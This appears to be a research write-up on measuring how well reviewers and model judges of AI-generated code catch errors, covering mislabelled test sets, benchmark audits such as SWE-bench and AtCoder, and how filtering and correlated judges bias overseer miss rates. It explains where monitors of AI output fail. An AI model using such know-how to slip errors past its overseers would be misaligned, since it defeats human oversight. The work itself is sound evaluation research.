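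Some errors get past every reviewer, and later use may not reveal them either, because a fault in a rarely used feature may never cause a complaint. But two people who review the same outputs independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, there are about 40. Together the two found 36 different errors, so about four remain.

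The estimate is usually too low because both reviewers tend to find the easy errors, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. An error that neither could recognise doesn't affect the calculation. It stays in the set with the label "correct", so an overseer who finds it is scored as raising a false alarm.

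## What happens when the stronger check is wrong

Hidden tests and reference answers miss some errors, as human reviewers do, and the outputs containing those errors end up in the comparison group of correct outputs. These checks also reject some correct outputs, which end up among the harvested errors. An overseer who rightly accepts one of these outputs then appears to miss an error.

Both can happen with the median function from the opening section. Suppose one hidden test calls the function with an empty list and expects `None`, although the task never mentions empty lists. A correct function that raises an exception fails this test and enters the set as a harvested error. If the hidden tests contained no list of even length, the faulty function would enter the comparison group as correct.

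### Why better generators make dirtier sets

*Contamination* is the share of outputs labelled wrong that are in fact correct. It depends on three quantities, all measured on the outputs that survive the weak check:

- a, the share of survivors that are correct
- r, the rate at which the stronger check rejects correct outputs
- d, the rate at which the stronger check catches wrong outputs

A share ar of the survivors is correct but fails the stronger check. A share (1 − a)d is wrong and fails it, as it should. Together they make up everything labelled wrong, so

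**contamination = ar / (ar + (1 − a)d)**

The table applies the same stronger check, with r = 0.02 and d = 0.9, to 10,000 survivors from each of two generators.

| | 70% of survivors correct | 97% of survivors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that the check rejects | 140 of 7,000 | 194 of 9,700 |
| Wrong outputs that the check catches | 2,700 of 3,000 | 270 of 300 |
| Total labelled wrong | 2,840 | 464 |
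| **Contamination** | **5%** | **42%** |
| Wrong outputs in the comparison group | 300 of 7,160 (4.2%) | 30 of 9,536 (0.3%) |

The better generator produces more correct outputs for the check to reject by mistake and far fewer wrong ones for it to catch. At a = 0.978, half of the supposed errors would be correct. Bringing contamination back down to 5% at a = 0.97 would require the check to reject no more than about one in 700 correct outputs. The comparison group, by contrast, becomes cleaner as the generator improves.

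The weak check raises contamination too, because it removes wrong outputs and leaves nearly all the correct ones. In the earlier example, half of a generator's programs are wrong and 8% of those pass the visible tests. The stronger check above would give a contamination of about 2% without the visible tests, but it gives 22% with them. The true figure would probably be higher, since errors that pass one set of tests may be harder for another set to catch, which lowers d.

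An experimenter can't observe a, the share of survivors that are correct, but can observe L, the share that fail the stronger check. Contamination equals ar/L, where r is the share of correct survivors that the stronger check rejects, so it can't exceed r/L. In Dong's study, L was 110/1,020, or about 0.11. If the hidden tests in that study rejected 2% of correct programs (an invented figure), up to 20 of the 110 harvested errors would actually be correct programs.

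### What contamination does to a score

Let c be the contamination, m the overseer's true miss rate and f its true false alarm rate. If the overseer treats mislabelled correct outputs like any others, the experiment will report

**apparent miss rate = (1 − c)m + c(1 − f)**

In the right-hand column of the table, an overseer that misses 10% of errors and accepts 90% of correct outputs would accept 27 of the 270 real errors and about 175 of the 194 correct outputs labelled wrong. The experimenter would count all 202 as misses among 464 items and report a miss rate of about 43%, even though the overseer was right to accept nearly seven out of eight of them.

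Contamination can also reverse a ranking. On the same set, an overseer that misses 20% of real errors and rejects half of all correct outputs would have an apparent miss rate of 33%. This is lower than the first overseer's apparent miss rate, even though the second overseer is worse in both respects, because it rejects many of the correct outputs that were mislabelled as wrong. An overseer that never made a mistake would appear to miss 42%.

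In principle, the experimenter could solve the equation for m and correct the score, but the answer is very sensitive to c. If the true miss rate is 10% and contamination is 42%, an experimenter who estimated contamination at 35% would correct the reported 43% to 18%. The equation may also fail for the mislabelled items, because a correct solution unusual enough to fail the tests may also look wrong to the overseer. For both reasons, relabelling the items is safer than correcting the score.

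Wrong outputs mislabelled as correct end up in the comparison group, where they distort the scores less. With the weaker generator, they would raise the first overseer's apparent false alarm rate from 10% to 13%, and with the stronger one they would barely change it. The larger problem is that they are missing from the harvested set, and they may include some of the subtlest errors.

### Six faulty pairs in a set of 120

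Mahmud measured the effect of bad labels on a real dataset of 120 pairs of correct and faulty circuit designs. A simulation had confirmed the labels of every pair, including six that Mahmud later removed because the "faulty" module did the same job as the correct one.

In three of the six pairs, the module contained the right logic but also an explicit delay, so its output arrived too late for the simulated clock. In the other three, the module differed from the reference only at the start of a simulation. One of these modules, which copies its input to its output, disagreed with the reference in two of 100 comparisons because the simulator did not run the copying instruction at time zero. All twelve reviewing models judged this module correct.

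The six modules made up 5% of the supposed errors but 59 of the 118 apparent misses. The effect varied greatly between reviewers.

| Reviewer | Miss rate with the six pairs | Miss rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.2% | 26.3% |

A few bad labels matter most for good overseers, because these overseers make few real mistakes. When Mahmud removed the six pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate fell by more than four-fifths, while Llama's fell by a tenth.

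The bad labels also produced a false finding. Ten of the faulty modules came from a generator with extra training, and most reviewers appeared to miss 30% to 50% of them, so reviewers seemed to have trouble spotting that generator's errors. But all of those misses came from the three modules with delays, and nine of the twelve reviewers missed nothing on the other seven. Bad labels can easily produce false findings like this because they tend to cluster in one source or one type of problem.

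One module labelled correct has the opposite problem. Its specification includes a Karnaugh map, a grid that gives the required output for each combination of inputs. The map requires a 1 for one combination, but the reference design returns 0. The module passes its simulation, but all twelve reviewers rejected it. They had read the specification correctly, yet the experiment counted their rejections as twelve false alarms.

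### Wrong programs that official tests accept

Contest sites are a popular source of stronger checks because experts write their tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs accepted by AtCoder, a programming contest site, to find out how many were wrong. The programs were all written by people and covered 106 problems, with up to 200 programs per problem.

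A coding agent wrote up to 50 test inputs designed to expose mistakes. It saw only the problem statement and one accepted solution, not the official tests or the programs being checked. The expected output for each input was the one that eight accepted solutions all produced. When the agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, its tests initially flagged 746 programs as suspicious.

| Reason for removing a program | Removed | Left |
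|---|---|---|
| None yet: the program failed the agent's tests without a wrong answer or crash on the official ones | – | 746 |
| The official tests had caught it for running too slowly | 10 | 736 |
| The failure did not recur reliably | 7 | 729 |
| Other accepted programs showed that the expected output was unreliable | 125 | 604 |
| The answers differed only by rounding | 15 | **589** |

The 589 remaining programs were each wrong on at least one legal input; 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. Together, the programs covered 74 of the 106 problems. Xie and colleagues then had a model write new solutions for these problems without seeing the expected outputs, and the results contradicted none of the wrong-answer findings. They used the code to explain each crash separately.

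These programs are 2.9% of the sample. If an experimenter used AtCoder's tests as the stronger check, an overseer that correctly rejected all of these programs would appear to have a false alarm rate of at least 2.9%. Four other agents found more such programs, raising the total to 906, or 4.4%. This is a minimum, because the agents can only report errors that their tests expose. The rate might differ for programs written by models, which may make different mistakes.

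Of the 729 programs that failed reliably, 140 (19%) were not confirmed as errors and were removed. Of the 125 programs removed for an unreliable expected output, 123 came from a single problem, where a bad answer key had caused them to be wrongly marked as failures. An agent that audits a stronger check can also reject correct work.

On a separate set of programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 1,136 that Codex's tests missed, so the audit doesn't show that Codex's tests should replace the official ones. An experimenter who has both sets of tests should run both and examine the cases on which they disagree.

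### Correct programs that tests reject

The tests in CodeContests, the dataset behind AlphaCode, reject some correct programs. In 2024, of the 122 test-split problems with Python solutions, 35 had at least one solution that was labeled correct but failed the tests. Some of these problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the statement promises a positive number.

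Wang and colleagues later found the same faults on a much larger scale when they compared CodeContests with CodeContests+. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of both the correct and the wrong programs. A harvest from such a problem would be nearly worthless, because the formula reduces to a when r and d are equal. If 70% of the survivors are correct, 70% of the "errors" will be correct as well.

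If the stronger check is broken on even one problem, it can mislabel a large share of the harvested set. Suppose there are 100 problems, each with 100 outputs that pass the weak check, 97 of them correct. On 99 problems the stronger check accepts every correct output and catches 90% of the wrong ones, so each problem yields about 2.7 errors. On the last problem it rejects all 100 outputs, including the 97 correct ones. Those 97 would make up 26% of the harvested set. Capping the set at four items per problem would reduce the mislabelled share to at most 1.5%.

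Requiring at least one correct output per problem would remove the broken problem, but also any problem that the generator can't solve. The two look the same until somebody checks them. Llama 3 70B solved all but one of 128 school arithmetic problems at least once in 10,000 attempts per problem, and the remaining problem had a wrong reference answer.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Problems that models often fail are an obvious place to harvest errors, but they are also more likely to have bad tests. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, even though three experts had approved every problem when OpenAI built the benchmark.

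In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. In one, the task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, take account of type hints. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour can run.

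In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one SymPy task describes a single fault in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the tests cover three faults that the developers had fixed together. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two.

These percentages apply to problems that o3 found difficult and can't be extended to the whole benchmark, though they imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. The 59.4% figure is also not a contamination rate. A patch for a faulty problem may still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the fault, so someone has to examine each failed patch to determine whether it is wrong.

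A model can pass a faulty test by remembering details that the task description leaves unclear, which hides the fault. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework involved. In a harvest from this task, a patch that matched the developers' choice would count as correct, while a reasonable patch from a generator that didn't remember the parameter could count as an error.

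OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and identified 249 as broken.

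This audit found that some of the stronger check's tests were too strict, while others barely tested the requested feature and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose the second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Agents may therefore be worse at noticing missing tests than unfair ones, though the engineers were more critical in general. Neither group closely examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

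### Repairing the check before the harvest

Using several independent solutions protects against a wrong answer key. When Xie and colleagues recalculated their results with a single reference solution, they kept only 92.5% of the 589 findings, but with three they kept all 589. The comparison includes only findings that had already survived every correction, so it doesn't show how many false accusations three solutions would have let through. Eight agreeing solutions had not prevented the 123 false accusations on a single problem.

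The solutions also have to be independent in practice. In a second experiment, on problems from Codeforces, Xie and colleagues let model-written programs vote on the expected outputs for 1,795 inputs. In 15 cases, more models supported a wrong answer than the correct one from the human reference solutions, because several had made the same mistake. For small inputs, a slow program that tries every possibility can show which answer is right. Such a program also exposed a new reference solution that was based on the same misreading of a problem as the programs it was supposed to judge.

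*Validators*, like the programs that checked the inputs for CodeContests+, reject test inputs that break a problem's rules. Across their five agents, Xie and colleagues kept 906 programs and discarded 1,094 that had failed only on illegal inputs. None of Codex's 589 findings had to be discarded for this reason, so agents evidently differ in how carefully they follow a problem's rules.

A model can write the validator but may overlook a rule. Wang and colleagues test each validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which catches validators that are too strict. They acknowledge that they have no automatic way to catch validators that leave out a rule. Xie and colleagues tested for missing rules by having a model from a different family construct 416 illegal inputs for a selection of problems, and the validators accepted none of them.

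Problems with several right answers need an additional program, a checker, that tests whether each answer meets the problem's requirements. If the task is to order jobs by their dependencies, for instance, the checker should confirm that every job comes after the ones it depends on. Comparing the answer with one stored order would reject most correct programs.

Validators can't detect a test that uses a legal input but checks for behavior the task doesn't specify. The experimenter can find such tests by trying to trace every test to a sentence in the specification. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, did this for thirteen hidden tests on four small Python tasks and found two with no basis in the specification. One required a function to leave its input list unchanged, and the other required a particular kind of error for invalid input. Tracing would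 also have exposed the test that imports `get_annotation`.

Gozel found both tests only after running the experiment, but had kept every program and could score them all again. Removing the tests did not change any count of wrong programs that the evaluator had accepted. It lowered the average share of hidden tests passed, from 0.68 to 0.52 on one task, because nearly every program had passed the unnecessary test. Keeping the outputs and the result of each individual test makes this kind of repair easier.

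Tracing doesn't reveal missing tests. To look for them, Gozel wrote sixteen deliberately broken programs, and the hidden tests caught fifteen. The one they missed sorted the caller's list as a side effect. One test checked for this, but its list was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing. Planted errors give a rough estimate of d, so they are useful even to an experimenter who wants to harvest natural ones. The estimate may be optimistic if the same person wrote the tests and thought of the errors.

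Some tests also give different results when run again on the same program. This happens with the tests for 11.3% of problems in SWE-bench Lite. It takes little effort to remove this source of error by running the stronger check several times and setting aside outputs whose label changes.

### Reviewing the labels after the harvest

Some bad labels will remain after all of this, so someone has to read a sample of the harvested errors. This is far more efficient than measuring r. To show that a strong generator's set is less than 5% contaminated, with a = 0.97 and d = 0.9, the experimenter would have to run about 2,000 known correct outputs through the stronger check without a single rejection. If the experimenter instead reviews 60 randomly chosen items labelled wrong and all 60 really are wrong, contamination is probably below 5%, since a set with 5% contamination would pass this review less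 than one time in twenty (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). The 60 should come from different problems, because one bad test can affect many outputs.

Items that every overseer accepts deserve particular attention, because overseers will often all accept a correct output that has the wrong label. But reviewing only those items is not enough. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted only three of Mahmud's six mislabelled modules, so such a review would have missed at least half of them.

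Dropping these items without reading them would be a serious mistake. Some will be real errors that are too subtle for any of the overseers, and finding such errors is a main purpose of the experiment. Suppose a set has 100 real errors, and one overseer misses twelve of them, including five that every overseer misses. Dropping those five lowers its miss rate from 12% to about 7%, although it is no better at finding errors.

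Reading the items and dropping only the mislabelled ones still makes overseers look better than they are, because mislabelled outputs that the overseer rejected stay in the set and count as errors it caught. Suppose the only overseer in the experiment is the earlier one that misses 20% of real errors and rejects half of all correct outputs. It accepts 97 of the 194 mislabelled outputs in the earlier table, and the review removes them. The other 97 remain and count as caught errors, so the overseer appears to miss only 54 of 367 errors, or 15%. This understatement is larger for overseers that reject more correct outputs.

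Choosing items for review without regard to the overseers' verdicts avoids this bias. Mahmud did this by looking for modules that had failed only a few comparisons in simulation or that contained explicit delays, neither of which depends on the verdicts. If time allows only a partial review, the experimenter can read all the unanimous acceptances plus a random sample of everything else, including outputs labelled correct, and give each sampled item more weight to represent the unread ones. The reviewers should not know the label or any overseer's verdict. Mahmud also reports results with and without the six pairs, so readers who consider a module with a misplaced delay faulty can use the original figures.

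## How the weak check changes which errors the overseer sees

The weak check removes almost all of a generator's errors of some kinds and very few of others, so the harvested errors are not a random sample of its mistakes, even if every label is right. An overseer's miss rate on the harvested set can therefore differ from its miss rate on all the generator's errors. The filtering makes the set harder for the overseer only if the overseer tends to miss the same errors as the weak check.

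### The miss rate after filtering

Suppose the experimenter sorts all of a generator's wrong outputs into kinds, such as crashes, boundary errors and misread specifications. Each kind has its own probability w that an error passes the weak check and probability m that the overseer misses it. Suppose also that, within a kind, the overseer is equally likely to miss errors that pass the check and errors that fail it.

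Let E[w] be the average of w over all the wrong outputs, so that common kinds count for more. This is the share of wrong outputs that pass the weak check. The share that pass the check and then also get past the overseer is E[mw], the average of the product. Dividing the second share by the first gives

**miss rate on harvested errors = E[mw] / E[w]**

The covariance of m and w, written Cov(m, w), is E[mw] − E[m]E[w]. It is positive when the overseer tends to miss the kinds of error that often pass the check, and negative when it tends to catch them. Substituting it into the formula gives

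**miss rate on harvested errors = E[m] + Cov(m, w) / E[w]**

The first term is the overseer's miss rate on all wrong outputs, and the second is the change that filtering makes to it. If the overseer misses every kind of error equally often, the covariance is zero and filtering doesn't change the miss rate, however many errors the check removes. Because the formula divides by E[w], the same covariance has a larger effect when the check is strict. A covariance of 0.02 adds 4 percentage points to the miss rate if half of the errors pass the check and 20 points if a tenth do.

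### One hundred wrong programs

An invented example shows the effect in both directions. A generator has written 100 wrong programs, and the weak check is a handful of visible tests. One overseer, the tester, runs each program on a few simple inputs. Another, the code reader, compares the code with the specification line by line but never runs it.

| Kind of error | Programs | Pass probability (w) | Programs that pass | Tester misses (m) | Code reader misses (m) |
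|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross failure | 60 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Boundary error | 30 | 0.50 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Misread specification | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| **Miss rate on all 100** | | | | **22%** | **33.5%** |
| **Miss rate on the 27 that pass** | | | | **46%** | **13%** |

On average, the tester misses 22 of the 100 programs: 3 gross failures, 12 boundary errors and 7 misread specifications. Of the 27 programs that pass the visible tests, the tester misses 0.15 + 6 + 6.3 = 12.45, or 46%. The formula gives the same result. The average of w is 0.27, the covariance is 0.1245 − 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.065, and 0.22 + 0.065/0.27 = 0.46.

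The code reader often overlooks gross failures, perhaps because a misspelled variable name is easy to read as the intended one. The visible tests remove nearly all programs with such failures and leave mostly errors that the code reader is good at finding. The covariance is −0.056, and the code reader's miss rate falls from 33.5% to about 13%.

Filtering therefore reverses the ranking of the two overseers. The tester is the better choice when no tests run before review, but when the visible tests run first, the tester lets through about 12 of the original 100 errors and the code reader only three or four. The tester then adds little because it repeats much of what the visible tests have already done.

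Making the weak check stricter widens the difference. Suppose the experimenter adds a second batch of similar visible tests, and each kind of error passes it with the same probability as before. This squares each w and leaves about 16 programs, 8 of them with misread specifications. The tester's miss rate rises to 55% and the code reader's falls to 8%. With more tests of this type, almost all the remaining errors would be misread specifications, and the two miss rates would approach 70% and 5%.

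### Earlier work on software reliability

The mathematics comes from research on critical systems, such as flight controls. Designers of these systems sometimes have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each output. If the versions failed independently, two versions that each fail once in a thousand inputs would fail together once in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this calculation is usually too optimistic. They define θ(x) as the share of all programmers' versions that would fail on input x. Two versions that different teams write without any contact both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

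**E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)**

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because both tend to fail on the difficult inputs. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If somebody picks one condition at random for both coins, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

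The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In one hypothetical case, a single version fails on about one input in 5,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen versions.

A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson supported the prediction. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts that they ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Systems that voted among three versions were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions.

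Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams work the same way and so find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed teams to use different methods. An input that is difficult with one method may then be easy with another, so in theory the versions can fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

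Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) extended the analysis from programs to checks in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They consider two ways of finding faults in one program, such as testing it and reading its code, and give each fault a probability of escaping each method. A fault that has escaped the first method is more likely than an average fault to escape the second if and only if the two probabilities have positive covariance across faults. If the weak check is the first method and the overseer is the second, harvested errors are harder than average for the overseer to catch under the same condition.

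Their model also covers using the same method twice. The covariance then becomes a variance, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, so it cannot be negative. If the same model serves as both weak check and overseer, judging afresh each time, the harvested errors will therefore be harder for it to catch than the average error, unless it finds all errors equally hard. It would be unfair to compare a reward model with others on wrong solutions that it has itself rated highly, like those in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

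### Testers and code readers on the same faults

Littlewood and colleagues also had data on whether testing and code checking miss the same faults, from an earlier experiment on simulated railway signalling programs. Computer science students learned either to test such programs or to check their code. After exclusions, 36 testers and 27 code checkers each examined two programs. Each program contained eight planted faults copied from ones researchers had seen at signalling contractors. The last row below treats testing as the weak check and code checking as the overseer, and its figures follow from the published averages.

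| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that a tester missed | 47% | 49% |
| Faults that a code checker missed | 41% | 44% |
| Covariance | +0.004 | −0.038 |
| Code checker's miss rate on faults that a tester had missed | 42% | 36% |

Filtering by tests would have made almost no difference in the first program, but in the second it would have left faults that were easier for code checkers to find. It would have tended to keep one fault that testers missed 94% of the time and code checkers missed only 15% of the time. It would have tended to remove another that 81% of code checkers missed but only 28% of testers did.

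Four of the sixteen faults involved labels that encode a train's permitted route by a complicated rule. Code checkers missed these 70% of the time, and testers missed them 29% of the time. For the other twelve faults, the miss rates were 33% for code checkers and 55% for testers. Within each group, the covariance was almost zero, so sorting the faults into two kinds accounted for nearly all the dependence between the methods. The formula for harvested errors assumes that such a sorting exists, and here a very simple one worked. Littlewood and colleagues call this surprising and suggest investigating whether it holds elsewhere.

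With only sixteen faults, a few different choices of fault could have reversed the sign of the covariance. The testers were also people who chose their own inputs, while the weak check in a harvest is usually a fixed set of automated tests. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that errors that get past tests are harder to find by reading the code.

### Judges that accept the same wrong programs

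Model judges tend to miss the same errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, write programs for 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems. Over three rounds of sampling, about 210 programs failed hidden unit tests. Three models then judged each program from the problem and the code alone. The generator had not been trained against any of the judges, unlike the generators in Zhou's self-play experiments.

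| Judge | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, the generator itself | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% |
| All three, if they erred independently | 6.9% |
| **All three, as measured** | **16.4%** |

The judges accepted the same wrong program 2.38 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The 95% confidence interval for the joint rate is 12% to 22%, but it should probably be somewhat wider because the three rounds used the same 120 problems. Zhou left out a fourth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, because it rejected nearly everything under a strict prompt and accepted nearly everything under a more lenient one.

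These figures also show roughly what happens when models serve as the weak check. Suppose Qwen3-8B sees a program only if the other two judges have both accepted it. Together they accept at most 44.5% of the wrong programs, because the stricter judge accepts no more than that. Qwen3-8B would therefore miss at least 0.164/0.445, or 37%, of the wrong programs it sees, compared with 26% of all the wrong programs.

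Zhou argues that all such judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If the check and the overseer are both more likely to accept errors that look more plausible, the covariance cannot be negative. Other explanations could also contribute, since two of the three judges belong to the same model family and some problems may be too hard for any of them.

The result concerns judges that read code, so it applies most directly to harvests that use a plausibility score as the weak check, as in mathematics. Tests run a program, and its appearance doesn't affect their results, so they may covary quite differently with an overseer who reads the code. For overseers who try out programs by hand, Wen and colleagues found that the two simplest tests agree with human verdicts almost as well as people agree with one another. But they pooled verdicts on right and wrong programs, so the covariance among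 wrong ones is unknown.

A plausibility score also changes which correct outputs the overseer sees. Suppose 90 of 100 correct solutions look ordinary and 10 look odd, and the score passes 90% of the ordinary ones and 20% of the odd ones. An overseer that rejects 5% of ordinary and 50% of odd correct solutions has a false alarm rate of 9.5% on all 100 but only 6% on the 83 that pass. If the overseer also tends to accept the plausible errors that the score passes, filtering will raise its miss rate and lower its false alarm rate, so it will look more lenient than it does on unfiltered work. This matters less when the weak check is a set of tests, because nearly all correct programs pass them.

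### Benchmarks that used a model as the filter

Designers of language benchmarks have deliberately used models as filters, a method called adversarial filtering. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) tested whether models could choose the most likely continuation of a short scene description. The team generated many wrong continuations with a language model and replaced those that a set of classifiers could easily tell from the real one. People answered 88% of the questions correctly, and the best models at the time about 59%. Within months, BERT, a newer language model, reached about 86%.

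For *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues repeated the process with BERT as part of the filter. BERT then scored below 50%, while people scored above 95%. The filter lowered BERT's score by keeping wrong answers that BERT often failed to reject, but it was probably not the only cause, because the new set also used a better generator and longer texts.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the filter's effect more directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered existing test sets with each of 18 models. Stronger filters produced harder sets, but the ranking of the tested models changed depending on which model did the filtering. In smaller experiments, questions that people had written to defeat a particular model lowered that model's score disproportionately.

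The two invented overseers show how large such an effect can be. On all 100 errors, the tester misses 22% and the code reader misses 33.5%. Using the tester's own verdicts as the weak check would reverse that ranking, because a fresh run of the tester would miss 45% of the errors that passed, while the code reader would miss 14%.

Phang and colleagues also found that the filter kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed. Items with doubtful labels are difficult for any model, so a filter that selects difficult items will also select mislabeled ones. In a harvested set, this would add to the contamination that grows when most outputs that pass the weak check are correct.

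### Which errors the overseer will face

The tester's miss rates of 22% and 46% are both correct, but they describe different populations. An estimate is biased if it differs systematically from the quantity the experimenter wants to know, so the experimenter has to choose that quantity before calling a harvested set biased.

If a team runs the same visible tests before every review, its overseer will see the same mix of errors as in the harvested set. The filtered miss rate of 46% is then the right estimate and needs no correction. If people instead read a model's code in a chat window before running anything, 22% is the better estimate.

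The check used in practice often differs slightly from the one in the experiment. If an error of a given kind passes the experiment's check with probability w and the check used in practice with probability t, each harvested error of that kind should have a weight of t/w. Suppose the team has since added tests for boundary cases, so that only 10% of boundary errors pass instead of 50%. Boundary errors get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the other kinds keep a weight of 1. The weighted set is equivalent to 3 gross failures, 3 boundary errors and 9 misread specifications, and the tester misses 51% of it. Fewer errors reach the tester than before, but the tester catches a smaller share of them.

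A new generator may also differ in how often it makes each kind of error. If it misreads specifications twice as often as the old one, those errors need twice the weight. Weighting cannot correct for misreadings that have become more subtle, because m itself has changed.

### Weighting the survivors

When the target is all of the generator's errors, t equals 1 for every kind and the weight is 1/w. Survey statisticians use the same correction when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample.

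| Kind of error | Harvested | Weight (1/w) | Restored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross failure | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Boundary error | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Misread specification | 9 | 1.11 | 10 |

Weighting restores the original mix of 60, 30 and 10, and the miss rates return to 22% for the tester and 33.5% for the code reader. These rates are averages over many harvests, and an estimate from a single harvest would be much less precise. Each gross failure stands for twenty programs, so changing the verdict on one moves the estimated miss rate by 20 percentage points. By the usual formula for unequal weights, the 27 programs carry about as much information as eight equally weighted ones.

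The experimenter also has to estimate w, by taking wrong outputs of each kind, including those that failed the weak check, and counting how many passed. Small values of w are the hardest to estimate and have the largest effect. If the experimenter estimated w for gross failures as 0.10 instead of 0.05, the weights would restore only 30 of the 60 gross failures, and the tester's estimated miss rate would be 29%.

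The stronger check can also distort the mix of errors. If it catches a share d of the errors of some kind, an error of that kind enters the set with probability wd, and its weight should be 1/(wd). Suppose the hidden tests catch every gross failure and boundary error but only half of the misread specifications. Weighting by 1/w would then give an estimate of five misread specifications instead of the actual ten. Planted errors of each kind can again be used to estimate d.

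Weighting fails completely when w is zero, because a kind of error that never passes the check will be missing however many errors are harvested. This failure can be hard to notice. Suppose that 40 of the 60 gross failures crash on every input and never pass, while the other 20 crash on only some inputs and pass 15% of the time. On average, three of the 60 (5%) still pass, so a weight of 20 restores the right total. But all three come from the group of 20, so the weighted sample contains no errors that crash on every input.

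Now suppose the code reader misses 70% of the programs that always crash and 10% of the other gross failures, which still averages to 50%. Programs that always crash fail the check, so the reader misses only 10% of the harvested gross failures. The weighted miss rate is then 9.5%, although the true rate is still 33.5%. The estimate is too low because the gross failures that pass the check don't resemble those that fail it, as the weighting requires. Sorting errors into finer kinds makes that resemblance more likely, but leaves fewer harvested errors of each kind for estimating miss rates.

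### Reviewing some of the discarded errors

An experimenter who still has the wrong outputs that failed the weak check can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the overseer a random sample of them. The miss rate on everything the generator gets wrong is then

**E[w] × (miss rate on harvested errors) + (1 − E[w]) × (miss rate on discarded errors)**

The experimenter does not have to classify the errors or assume anything about how they behave, and errors that never pass the check no longer cause a problem. The experimenter needs only one other number, E[w], the share of wrong outputs that pass, which the harvest log provides.

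In the invented example, the tester misses 13% of the 73 discarded programs, and the code reader misses 41%. The tester misses 46% of the harvested programs, so its overall miss rate is 0.27 × 46% + 0.73 × 13% = 22%. Comparing an overseer's miss rates on harvested and discarded errors also shows the sign of the covariance. With a hundred errors of each kind, the tester's overall miss rate would have a margin of error of between 5 and 6 percentage points, and the difference between 46% and 13% would be far too large to be chance.

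With such a comparison group, reviewers spend time on programs that no working team would send for review. The stronger check must also label the discarded outputs, since some of them may be correct. A long run of crude failures may change what human overseers look for, so it is safer to randomly assign each reviewer to one of the two groups of errors. A model that judges each output in a fresh conversation can review both groups.

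For long answers that people check, the comparison group would be errors that a rater had noticed, like the natural bugs in OpenAI's CriticGPT study.

### Using several weak checks

An overseer that does badly on one harvested set may be weak in general, or it may only tend to miss the same kinds of errors as the check that produced the set. Harvesting from the same outputs with a different check helps to tell which is true. The next table shows the results of a second invented check on the 100 wrong programs. In this check, a model reads the code and accepts 40% of the gross failures, 40% of the boundary errors and 20% of the misread specifications.

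| Weak check | Errors that pass | Tester's miss rate | Code reader's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 22% | 33.5% |
| A few visible tests | 27 | 46% | 13% |
| A model that reads the code | 38 | 19% | 35% |

Each overseer does worse on the set collected with a check that works the way the overseer does. An experimenter who used only the visible tests would have concluded that the code reader was far better. With both sets, the experimenter can see that the ranking depends on the check and can use the results from the set that best matches the intended use. Pooling the sets would hide this dependence, so it is better to report them separately.

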